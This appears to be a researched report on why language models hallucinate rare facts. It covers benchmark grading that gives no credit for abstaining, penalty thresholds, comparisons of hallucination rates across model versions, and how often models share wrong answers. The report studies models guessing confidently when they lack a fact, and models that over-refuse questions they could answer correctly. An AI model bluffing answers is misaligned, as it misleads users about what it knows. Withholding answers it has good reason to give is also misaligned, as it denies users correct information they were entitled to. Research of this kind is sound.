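These signals concern the name, not the particular fact. By the researchers' definition, Eliot could count as known to a model that knew the town's state and county but not its founding year. The familiarity signal might then be active when the model has no year to retrieve. Anthropic has proposed this as a cause of hallucination in its model Claude. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* introduces research that found that Claude declines unfamiliar questions by default and that signals for known names switch this default off. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* notes that this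 sometimes happens when it shouldn't. For example, the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even if the model lacks the fact asked for.

This would fit the gap in IKP between names and dates for prominent subjects. It would also fit the results of most models tested on both IKP and PhantomBench, which guessed less often about PhantomBench's invented subjects than about IKP's most obscure facts. But this support is only indirect, because neither test measured what happens inside the models.

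Ferrando and colleagues also found a signal that comes closer to detecting a missing fact. In a chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B, it is active just before the model answers. When a wrong answer was compared with a right one, the signal was stronger before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In ordinary text, it responds to phrases such as "the cause of the fire remains under investigation". The test left out questions that the model refused, so whenever the signal was active before a wrong answer, the model had answered anyway.

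### Failed recall

A model sometimes answers wrongly even though it has stored the fact. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) looked for correct answers inside eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 questions from PopQA and examined the questions where the first token of the correct answer did not get the highest score.

One of their methods applies the model's final scoring step to its middle layers, as if the model had to answer early. They counted a failure as "readable" if the correct first token scored higher in those layers than up to eight alternatives, which were answers to other questions of the same kind, such as other people's birthplaces for a question about someone's birthplace. They repeated the test with two methods trained on a separate set of questions to read the middle layers.

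| Method | Share of failures with a readable answer |
|---|---|
| The model's own scoring step | 23–42% |
| The same step, with a learned correction for each layer | 33–43% |
| A probe trained to pick out correct answers | 27–31% |
| Control: the same probe trained on random labels | 10–15% |
| All three methods agree | 10–16% |

A random choice among nine candidates would be right 11% of the time, close to the control. The trained probe did two to three times as well, so the middle layers contain some information about answers the model failed to give. But the methods often disagreed about which answers were readable. A readable answer may also reflect a good clue rather than a stored fact. For example, a Polish-sounding name could raise Warsaw above Lima as a birthplace even if the model had never learned where the person was born.

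Stronger evidence comes from asking the same question in different formats. For each model, Ruscio and Thompson found between 18 and 45 cases where one format produced the correct answer and another did not. They copied the model's internal state from the successful attempt into the failed one, about three-quarters of the way through the layers, and let the model continue. This corrected the first token in 56–89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when they copied the state from a different question. In these cases the model could produce the answer in one format, so it probably failed to recall it in the other. DeepSeek V4 Pro's large gain in IKP when it reasoned before answering also suggests that some wrong answers are failures of recall.

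A token's score depends partly on how strongly the model's final internal state points in that token's direction. When the researchers raised this value for the correct token to a level typical of the model's successes, that token ranked first in 83–92% of failures. This shows how much extra support the correct token needed. It does not show that the model had stored the fact, because the researchers had to know the correct answer to choose which token to raise. Readable failures were, if anything, slightly harder to correct this way than unreadable ones.

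Even when the models got the first token right, only 31–38% of their full answers were correct. PopQA's answers are mostly names, but the same problem would affect a founding year such as 1810. If the first token contains only the first digits, the model still has to supply the rest.

We can't tell from these experiments what share of errors on rare facts are failures of recall. The models tested, including a second group from the Qwen3 family, had at most 14 billion parameters, and the cases that succeeded in one format are a small, selected set. Failed recall and missing knowledge can also produce the same wrong answer, so a user can't distinguish them from a single response.

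### Where the default guess comes from

When a model finds little evidence for any one answer, its general preferences for certain tokens have more influence. Ruscio and Thompson estimated these preferences by averaging a model's final internal state over all 500 questions and calculating the score this average state would give each token. In 67–82% of failures, the average state gave the model's wrong token a higher score than the correct one. It also tended to give higher scores to tokens that are common in ordinary text, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.57.

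Part of this pattern is expected, because the comparison uses whichever wrong token won, and a token with a high starting score is more likely to win. A preference for common tokens can't be the whole explanation. Removing the part of the internal state associated with token frequency weakens the default guess but doesn't supply the missing fact, and when the researchers did this, only 2–5% of failures turned into correct first tokens.

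Fine-tuning can change the answer a model defaults to when it lacks the fact. In the overshadowing experiments, fine-tuning on a few invented events was enough to make Dubai the usual answer to a question about where an event took place. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found more generally, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, that when a fine-tuned model is asked about something unfamiliar, its answer tends to resemble the responses it saw during fine-tuning for other unfamiliar questions.

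Suppose the fine-tuning examples give the correct founding years of many towns that the model has no information about. The model has nothing earlier to link each town to its year, but it can easily learn that the answer should be a year and which years are common. When asked about another unfamiliar town, it will tend to give one of those common years, even though every example was correct. If the examples instead use "I don't know" as the answer, the model can learn to give that answer to unfamiliar questions.

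## How post-training decides between guessing and abstaining

Developers can train a model to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, but many assistants still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the grading of the tests that developers use to compare models. This argument is separate from their theorem about the singleton rate, which explains why a model makes errors after pretraining but not why post-training doesn't remove them.

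### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, and an abstention earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero. A random guess at someone's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

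They describe the proof as trivial, and it matters less than how common this grading is. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined, including GPQA, SWE-bench (which asks models to repair software) and Humanity's Last Exam, give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate each response from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may get a lower rating than a fair response that contains a hallucination.

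Suppose Model A abstains whenever it is unsure, and Model B is identical except that it guesses. Model B will do better on nearly all of these tests, so a developer who chooses between versions by their scores will tend to release it. Adding a hallucination test helps only a little, because Model A still loses on the others. Kalai and colleagues contrast this with the habit of starting responses with "Certainly". A single test is enough to train that habit away, because dropping the word, unlike abstaining, doesn't lower a model's scores on other tests.

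### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Now suppose a wrong answer costs k points, and an abstention still earns zero. A guess with a probability p of being right earns p − k(1 − p) points on average. This is above zero when

**p > k / (1 + k)**

A test designer can therefore choose a confidence threshold, t, and set the penalty to match it:

**k = t / (1 − t)**

With this penalty, a guess earns (p − t)/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive if p is above t and negative if it is below. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 requires 3 points and 0.9 requires 9. A threshold of 0 is ordinary grading. (The paper gives the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but that corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.)

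For example, suppose a model faces 100 questions. It is 95% sure of its answers to 60 of them and 60% sure of its answers to another 20. The last 20 ask for birthdays it has never seen. If its confidence is accurate, three strategies would give these average results:

| Strategy | Correct | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
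| Answer everything | 69 | 31 | 69 | 38 | −24 | −210 |
| Abstain on the birthdays | 69 | 11 | 69 | 58 | 36 | −30 |
| Answer only the 60 it is 95% sure of | 57 | 3 | 57 | 54 | 48 | 30 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing the birthdays never lowers the score and adds about 0.05 points, too little to show in the table. At a penalty of 1, it is best to abstain on the birthdays. At a penalty of 3 or more, it is best to abstain on the 60% answers too.

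Some human exams already penalize wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam, the JEE, and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues want tests of language models to do the same and to state the confidence threshold in each question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. A single model could then do best at every threshold by adjusting its caution, instead of having to guess how much caution the test rewards. They call this ability behavioral calibration. Researchers could check for it by asking the same questions at several thresholds and comparing how often the model is right and wrong at each. Kalai and colleagues also want these instructions in the tests that developers already use, such as SWE-bench, not just in separate tests of hallucination.

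### Objections to the argument

A penalty helps only if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. Suppose a model is 80% confident in answers that are right only half the time. At a threshold of 0.75, where a wrong answer loses 3 points, it will still answer and lose a point on average each time (0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1). The penalty doesn't stop this model from guessing, but it does lower the model's score for overconfidence, which ordinary grading does not, so developers would have a reason to correct it. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that models' internal activity contains information about whether an answer is correct.

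Any particular threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Giving the wrong drug dose does more harm than naming the wrong film director, so no single penalty suits both. Kalai and colleagues accept this but argue that stating the threshold still makes the grading fair, even if the test designer picks it at random.

Some answers don't fit the categories of correct, wrong and "I don't know". Someone who asks for Adam Kalai's birthday might find "sometime in autumn" useful, but a test that requires an exact date would give it no credit. The paper acknowledges that its three categories leave out such answers and treat small and large errors alike, but argues that three categories are still better than two.

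Penalties also make it harder to measure what a model knows. Li removed the penalty from IKP for roughly this reason, since its size was one more setting that could change the results. Adding a penalty can reverse a ranking. GPT-4.1's overall accuracy on IKP is 77% and Claude Opus 4.7's is 68%, but GPT-4.1 gives wrong answers to about 22% of questions and Opus 4.7 to about 5%. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer gives GPT-4.1 about 55 and Opus 4.7 about 62. GPT-4.1 answers more questions correctly, but when Opus 4.7 gives an answer, it is more likely to be correct. A test can show both differences by reporting accuracy and the hallucination rate separately.

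Kalai and colleagues identify an incentive to guess, but they don't show that it caused any particular model's behaviour. All the major developers face much the same public tests, yet their models differ in how often they guess, so the tests alone don't determine how often a model guesses.

### How much models differ

Li calls the split between wrong answers and refusals a "vendor fingerprint". In the three hardest tiers of IKP, Li reports hallucination rates of 98–99% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, 3–4% for the mini and nano versions of GPT-5, and 11% on average for Claude models. Li's per-tier results support the GPT-4.1 figures and give 4–5% for the small GPT-5 models, but they imply an average of about 18% for Claude. Claude models answered about 12% of all questions in these tiers wrongly, so the 11% may be a share of all questions.

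The next table shows rates for T5 to T7 combined, calculated from Li's rounded per-tier results. All the models answered without extended reasoning.

| Model | Accuracy, T5–T7 | Hallucination rate, T5–T7 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 39% |
| GPT-5 mini | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 91% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6% | 4% |
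| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 97% |

Claude models guess less than most, but the guessing rate seems to depend more on the particular model than on its developer. OpenAI's rate fell from 98% for GPT-4.1 to 17% for GPT-5.1, then rose to 91% for GPT-5.5. Google's two Gemini 2.5 models are 75 percentage points apart.

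Accuracy and the hallucination rate tend to rise together in this table, partly because a model that attempts more questions gets more right and more wrong. But a model can be accurate without guessing freely. Claude Fable 5's accuracy is close to GPT-5.5's, and its hallucination rate is a third as high.

Different models also have different training data, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of post-training. Comparing models built on the same base comes closer. Nex-N1 is a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 that another developer trained further. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 17% of questions in T5 to T7 correctly and 14% wrongly. Nex-N1 answered about 1% correctly and 3% wrongly, and abstained on nearly all the rest. It also abstained on about half of the easier T3 questions, where DeepSeek-V3.1 was right 89% of the time. Further training can make a model forget facts, so Nex-N1 may have lost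 some of this knowledge. But if forgetting were the only change, it would have guessed more often.

### Answers that cautious models withhold

In IKP, the clearest drop in accuracy between successive versions of a model is from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, from 73% to 51% overall. Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions in T5, while 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Li writes that the older model was bluffing where the newer one refused, but most of 3.7 Sonnet's answers in T5 were correct.

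| Tier | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (correct / wrong) | Claude Sonnet 4 (correct / wrong) | Share of the older model's extra answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 77% / 8% | 15% / 1% | 90% |
| T6 | 37% / 19% | 2% / 3% | 69% |
| T7 | 11% / 22% | 2% / 6% | 36% |

The last column treats the difference between the two models as a set of extra answers from the older model. In T5, the older model gave 62 percentage points more correct answers and 7 points more wrong ones, so about 90% of the extra answers were right. By the threshold rule, withholding them makes sense only if the user wants answers with a confidence above 90%. In T7, most of the extra answers were wrong, and abstaining as Sonnet 4 did is the better choice at any threshold above about 0.36. But Sonnet 4 abstained on nearly everything in all three tiers, so its abstentions did not distinguish well between questions it had a good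 chance of answering correctly and questions it had almost no chance of answering correctly.

This assumes that Sonnet 4 knows about as much as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li says the older model's answers make this plausible but can't prove it. Stronger evidence comes from Claude Opus 4.1, which Li tested with and without extended reasoning. It got 25% of T5 right and 1% wrong when it answered directly, and 71% right and 6% wrong when it reasoned first. As with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model had probably stored many of the facts it had declined to give.

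IKP gives no credit for facts a model has stored but doesn't state, so Li treats size estimates for models that often refuse to answer as lower bounds. Refusals also complicate comparisons over time. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62% on IKP, down from 74% for Opus 4.6, and Li attributes the drop to more refusals, not to a smaller model.

Caution need not cost this much. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini had almost the same accuracy in every tier, but very different numbers of wrong answers:

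| Tier | Accuracy, GPT-4o mini | Accuracy, GPT-5 mini | Wrong answers, GPT-4o mini | Wrong answers, GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T4 | 65% | 65% | 32% | 5% |
| T5 | 25% | 25% | 48% | 2% |
| T6 | 7% | 7% | 71% | 3% |
| T7 | 5% | 4% | 60% | 6% |

If the two models know roughly the same amount, OpenAI removed over 80% of the wrong answers in T4 and at least 90% in the harder tiers while losing almost no correct ones. GPT-5 mini may know more than it states, in which case it withholds some correct answers, and these figures don't show how many. Either way, a user who switched from the older model to GPT-5 mini would get about as many correct answers and far fewer wrong ones.

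The threshold rule suggests how reinforcement learning could produce either outcome. If training rewards correct answers and treats wrong answers and abstentions alike, the model learns to guess. If it also penalises wrong answers, the model learns to abstain when its chance of being right is below the threshold. With a large penalty, a model that can't tell its good guesses from its bad ones does best by abstaining on almost everything, because abstaining earns zero and guessing earns less on average. A model that can tell them apart can keep answering when it is likely to be right. Sonnet 4's results look more like the first case and GPT-5 mini's more like the second, but IKP measures only the finished models, so we can't tell from it what rewards either company used.

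### AA-Omniscience

Unlike IKP, AA-Omniscience, a test from the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, subtracts points for wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues released the original version in November 2025, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for current models. One question requires the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong.

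The prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

**100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions**

A wrong answer therefore loses as many points as a correct one gains, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. Partly correct answers and abstentions score 0. In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth.

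The table shows four of the launch results. The share of wrong answers follows from the other two rates, and the last two index values are estimates based on that share.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong ÷ all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 4.8 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | just above 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |
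| GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate models, but GPT-5 guessed so often that its index was well below zero. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate but still scored below zero, because its accuracy was so low that even with modest guessing, its wrong answers outnumbered its correct ones. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index because it was nearly as accurate as GPT-5 and Grok 4 and guessed less.

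The next model to take the lead did so mainly by being more accurate. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 and was 14 percentage points more accurate than Grok 4. That implies it answered about 53% of questions correctly and about 40% wrongly, so it gave wrong answers to roughly 85% of the questions it did not get right. A model can have both high accuracy and a high hallucination rate, because the hallucination rate covers only the questions it does not get right.

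By late 2026, some models combined much better knowledge with much more caution. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it than on the original. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with an index of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, and only Gemini 4 Argon's was lower, at 4%.

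These figures imply that out of 100 questions, Fable 5.1 answers 68 correctly and about 22 wrongly, a hallucination rate of about 69%, while Gemini 4 Carbon answers about 59 correctly and 5 wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point; otherwise Fable 5.1 does. Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on the test, still guesses at most of the questions it can't answer, while Gemini 4 Carbon, about nine points less accurate, rarely does. Argon has an even lower hallucination rate but did not place in the top three. Its index is no more than 46, so its accuracy can't be above about 48%.

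Training on published questions is unlikely to explain much of this. Artificial Analysis releases some of the questions and keeps the others private. When it launched the new version in October 2026, the scores of 86 models on the public and private sets had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points.

Hallucination rates from different tests are not interchangeable. Claude Opus 4.1 has a rate of 48% on AA-Omniscience, but in the hardest tiers of IKP its rate is about 7% when it answers directly and 17% when it reasons first. GPT-5's rates are 81% on AA-Omniscience and 39% in those IKP tiers. The prompts can't easily explain the gap, since AA-Omniscience tells models to abstain if they are unsure and most IKP questions don't. The kind of question may matter more. A model has a lot of related knowledge from which to build a plausible answer to an expert-level question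 about coal coke or contract law, but very little when it is asked about an unfamiliar researcher.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model doesn't know

Post-training can also unintentionally make a model guess more. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024), cited by Kalai and colleagues, found that simple fine-tuning on new information can lower hallucination rates at first and then raise them.

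A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning first teaches the model the form of a good answer, which helps it use the facts it has already stored. If training continues, the model may also memorise answers that nothing in its pretraining supports. It may then give equally specific answers about other unfamiliar subjects, which would fit the findings of Kang and colleagues.

If so, whether a training example is harmful depends on the model as well as the example, because a fact that one model knows may be new to another. A developer could test what the model knows before choosing the examples, or stop training before the model memorises the answers it didn't already know.

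The same problem could arise in distillation, where one model is trained on the outputs of another. The larger "teacher" can answer questions that the smaller "student" can't. DeepSeek used outputs from its R1 model, which has 671 billion parameters, to train a version of Llama with 70 billion. In the three hardest IKP tiers, the hallucination rate is about 16% for Llama 3.3 70B, 42% for R1 and 53% for the distilled Llama. The distilled model is only slightly more accurate than Llama 3.3 70B (18% compared with 15%), so it seems to have acquired R1's tendency to answer but little of its knowledge. This comparison can't settle the question, because it covers only one pair of models and the distilled model also learned to reason before answering, which may have changed its behaviour in other ways.

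Kalai and colleagues note, however, that other kinds of post-training, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, have reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions that models picked up from their training data. These errors are easier to correct one at a time because people keep asking about the same ones. There are far too many obscure founding years to correct this way, so a general habit of abstaining matters more for those.

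### Reasoning before answering

The average gain of 2.3 percentage points from reasoning on IKP, greatest in the middle tiers and absent in T7, hides large changes in both directions. Accuracy rose for only 18 of the 30 models that Li compared, and the changes ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 17. In the hardest tiers, many of these changes come from how readily the model answers. The table shows results for T5 to T7 combined, again calculated from Li's per-tier figures:

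| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with reasoning | Hallucination rate, direct | Hallucination rate, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 19% | 49% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 13% | 35% | 7% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% | 91% | 91% |
| Grok 4.20 | 40% | 29% | 100% | 21% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42% | 22% | 28% | 6% |

When they reasoned first, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 answered more questions and got more right and more wrong, while Grok 4.20 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered fewer and got fewer right and fewer wrong. GPT-5.5 guessed almost every time it didn't know the answer, whether or not it reasoned first, and its accuracy didn't change. Li likewise attributes most of the losses in accuracy to models refusing more often when they reason.

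For DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning added about 31 percentage points of correct answers and 24 points of wrong ones. That raises the model's score if wrong answers carry no penalty, raises it slightly if the penalty is 1, and lowers it a lot if the penalty is 3. For Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning added about 22 points of correct answers and 5 points of wrong ones, which would raise its score even with a penalty of 3.

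The same pattern may explain an unusually large gain for one of OpenAI's "Pro" models, which use more computation on each answer. Li found that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 5.5 points higher than GPT-5.4, while the Pro versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 scored only about one point higher than the standard versions. GPT-5.4 Pro also guessed much more, with a hallucination rate of about 90% in the hardest tiers, compared with 59% for GPT-5.4. Some of its extra correct answers may therefore be ones that GPT-5.4 could have given if it had abstained less.

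Reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model guess more. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the two lowest hallucination rates on the current AA-Omniscience, both at their "high" reasoning setting.

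## How often different models give the same wrong answer

Two models that guess equally often may give the same wrong answers or completely different ones. Among questions that both models answer incorrectly, the shared-error rate is the fraction on which they give the same answer. It excludes questions that either model answers correctly or declines to answer, because otherwise two accurate models would look very similar just from both being right most of the time.

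### How much agreement to expect by chance

Two models can give the same wrong answer by luck. Write p_A(w) for the probability that model A gives a particular wrong answer w when it is wrong, and p_B(w) for the same probability for model B. If the models choose independently, the probability that both give w is the product of the two. Adding these products for all the possible wrong answers gives the chance baseline:

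**chance baseline = Σ p_A(w) × p_B(w)**

A multiple-choice question with four options has three wrong ones. If both models answer wrongly and are equally likely to choose any of the three, the baseline is 3 × (1/3 × 1/3), or 1/3. If a question asks for a town's founding year without giving options, and there are 100 equally likely wrong years, the baseline is 100 × (0.01 × 0.01), or 1%. A shared-error rate of 30% would be slightly below chance on the first question and 30 times chance on the second.

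Some wrong answers are usually more likely than others, and the baseline rises when two models tend towards the same ones. If both models choose one of three wrong options 70% of the time and the others 20% and 10% of the time, the baseline is 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 54%. If both give 1800 in 20% of their wrong answers about founding years and spread the rest evenly over 99 other years, the baseline is nearly 5%. A rate well above the equal-likelihood baseline therefore shows that two models tend towards the same wrong answers, but not that they were trained on the same false statement or that one learned from the other.

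### High agreement on multiple-choice tests

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors on two public leaderboards. Stanford's HELM leaderboard had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. A leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions. These questions had 3 to 10 options, and over 80% had 10.

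On Helm, the average shared-error rate was 60%, compared with the 33% expected if models chose among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with an expected 13%. The rate was higher than random choice would produce for 97.5% of model pairs on Helm and for every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

Models from the same company agreed more often than models from different companies, but on Helm, accuracy mattered more than company. Kim and colleagues fitted a regression to the agreement rates for all pairs of models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, it predicts a rate of 60%. Coming from the same company adds 2 percentage points. If both models are instead one standard deviation more accurate than average, the predicted rate rises to about 74%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds 5 points,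 while a shared company adds 7 and a shared base architecture adds 8.

Better models make more similar mistakes because they make fewer careless or random errors. The questions they still get wrong are more likely to have a tempting wrong option or a faulty answer key. Two strong models would tend to choose the same answer on both kinds of question, even if their developers had nothing in common.

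A more recent test found even higher agreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 four-option questions that legal experts had reviewed. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

How far 87% exceeds chance depends on how it was averaged. If it is the average over pairs of failing models, chance agreement is 33%, as on Helm. But it could also be the average share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, and chance agreement is much higher by that measure. With two failing models choosing at random, the average share is 67%, because it can't be lower than half. With three it is 63%, and with only one it is always 100%. Either way, 87% is above chance, but the gap could be about 20 points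 instead of 54.

Some of this agreement comes from the design of the questions. Manrique and colleagues found that models tended to miss questions whose correct option was "both" or "none of the above", choosing a specific, plausible option instead. A few of the hardest questions relied on a document the models hadn't received, or on a court ruling more recent than their training data. The models had to choose an option anyway, so they probably picked whichever sounded most reasonable.

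They also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, and the groups matched the models' ability more closely than the company that made them. Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But this comparison includes correct answers, so accuracy explains part of the similarity. Opus 4.5 was right 87% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 90.5% of the time, so they would agree on at least 77% of the questions even if they never gave the same wrong answer.

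Models can agree on an answer even when there is no fact to know. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had models invent concepts and write four-option questions about them, then had a range of models answer. The answering models chose the option marked as correct by the model that wrote the question 54% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The figure rose to 86% when the model writing the question had first written a passage about the concept and based the question on it, although the answering models didn't see the passage.

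These figures measure agreement with the author of a question, not how often models make the same error. But no training document could have supplied the answers, so the models must have guessed from the wording. Most models would tend to pick an option that fits the name of an invented concept or repeats a word from the question. High agreement on a multiple-choice test can therefore come from similar guessing habits, even when the models share no false belief.

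### Almost no agreement between vendors in IKP

IKP's questions have no listed options. Li compared the wrong answers of pairs of models on the 400 questions in T5 and T6, leaving out any question that either model declined to answer. Across pairs from different vendors that got at least 10 of the same questions wrong, the two models gave the same wrong answer to a median of 0% and a mean of 2% of those questions. Versions of the same underlying model often gave the same wrong answer to 30–55% of the questions they both got wrong. Li concludes that independently trained models essentially never give the same wrong answer about a rare fact.

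| Test | Wrong answers available | Baseline if all are equally likely | Average shared-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 3 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 2 to 9, mostly 9 | 13% | 42% |
| Colombian law test | 3 | 33%, or higher, depending on the averaging | 87% |
| IKP, T5 and T6, different vendors | No fixed list | About 1% for a question with 100 plausible years | 2% |

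A lower baseline explains part of the difference. The rate is roughly twice the baseline on Helm, three times on the Hugging Face leaderboard and perhaps twice in IKP, so by that comparison the three look alike. But ratios are misleading here, because a rate can't exceed 100%, and on Helm that is only three times the baseline. Another approach is to ask how far the rate has moved from the baseline towards complete agreement:

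**(rate − baseline) / (1 − baseline)**

This gives 40% for Helm, 34% for the Hugging Face leaderboard and about 1% for IKP, assuming a baseline of 1%. Even after allowing for the number of possible answers, models tend strongly to give the same wrong answers on the leaderboards, but hardly at all in IKP.

### Listed options and different kinds of question

Models probably give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions partly because question writers choose wrong options that look plausible. Suppose three models don't know when Eliot, Maine, was founded. Without options, they might answer 1713, 1790 and 1820, so no two share an error. If they have to choose between 1810 (the correct year), 1795, 1950 and 2005, any model that gets it wrong will probably choose 1795, because 1950 and 2005 are far too late for an old New England town. The models would then appear to share an error, although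 none of them would have answered 1795 without the options.

The two leaderboards fit this explanation, since agreement was lower on the one with more options, but their questions and models also differ. IKP differs from both in subject as well as format. Leaderboard questions mostly cover academic and professional subjects, where a wrong answer can come from a common misunderstanding. Few people have any belief about the founding year of Eliot, so there is no common misunderstanding for models to learn.

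None of these studies gave the same models the same rare-fact questions both with and without answer options, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the format and how much from the kind of question.

### Abstentions and missing questions

Most multiple-choice tests require an answer, but models in IKP can say that they don't know, which removes the question from the comparison. This probably raises the shared-error rate. If a model abstains when it has no idea, the comparison loses its arbitrary guesses, which rarely match another model's. The wrong answers that remain are ones the model has some reason to believe, and another model may have the same reason.

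Abstentions make the rates for individual pairs unreliable. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 were both wrong on only 12 of the 400 questions. If the true rate for such a pair were 5%, the chance of seeing no matches would still be 54% (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). So for pairs with few shared failures, a median of 0% is consistent with a true rate of several percent. The mean doesn't have this problem, because the occasional pair with one or two matches offsets the many pairs with none.

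The choice of tiers also removes some shared errors, because T5 and T6 contain no questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro answered incorrectly during sorting. Gemini also took the law test, which gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. It got 29 of the 305 questions wrong, and the 15 models together made about 1,160 errors. Even if all 15 models had failed those 29 questions, that would account for only 435 errors, so more than 60% of the errors were on questions that Gemini answered correctly.

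Removing Gemini's failures from the law test would leave most of the errors in place, so it seems unlikely to reduce agreement from 87% to anything like 2%. The effect could be larger for rare facts, since Li left out T7, which has 200 questions. Li suggests using T7 questions to enlarge the sample. This would also add questions that every landmark failed, though faulty answer keys are more of a problem there.

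### What counts as the same answer

The matching rule raises more serious doubts. Of the 400 questions in T5 and T6, 159 are the two-part questions about researchers. Two models might both wrongly say that a researcher works in machine learning, but one might add an invented paper and the other an invented university. If a match requires the whole answer to be the same, these questions will almost never produce one.

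This can't explain the whole gap. If researcher questions make up 40% of a pair's shared failures and the two models' wrong answers to them never match, a measured rate of 2% means a rate of 3.3% on the other questions. Even if researcher questions made up 80%, the rate on the rest would be 10%, still far below the rates on the leaderboards.

Differences in wording could hide many more matches. Li counts two answers as a match if they are the same after normalisation, but doesn't specify what normalisation involves. It usually means ignoring capital letters, punctuation and extra spaces. Under such a rule, "1790" would match "1790." but not "Eliot was founded in 1790". In one of Li's examples, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the capital of France as just "Paris", while GPT-4o answered in a full sentence.

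One of Li's checks suggests that the rule misses reworded answers. Nvidia made Nemotron 70B by training Llama 3.1 70B further, and the two models answer nearly the same rare-fact questions correctly. Of the T5 and T6 questions that at least one of them answered correctly, both were right on 81%. Yet their wrong answers matched on only 8% of the questions that both failed, which is one question out of 12. According to Li, this is because Nvidia's training changed how the model words its wrong answers. If so, rewording could also hide shared errors between models from different vendors, whose styles probably differ more.

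The low mean of 2% is itself a reason for suspicion. In an audit, Li replaced about half of the Wikidata questions in T6 and T7 with other kinds of question. Some of the new ones, such as which country a cape or lake is in, have only a few plausible wrong answers. If one in ten of a pair's shared failures were on such questions, and the two models matched on a fifth of those by guessing, the overall rate would be 2% even with no matches on any other question. The mean is therefore about as low as guessing could be expected to produce, and possibly lower.

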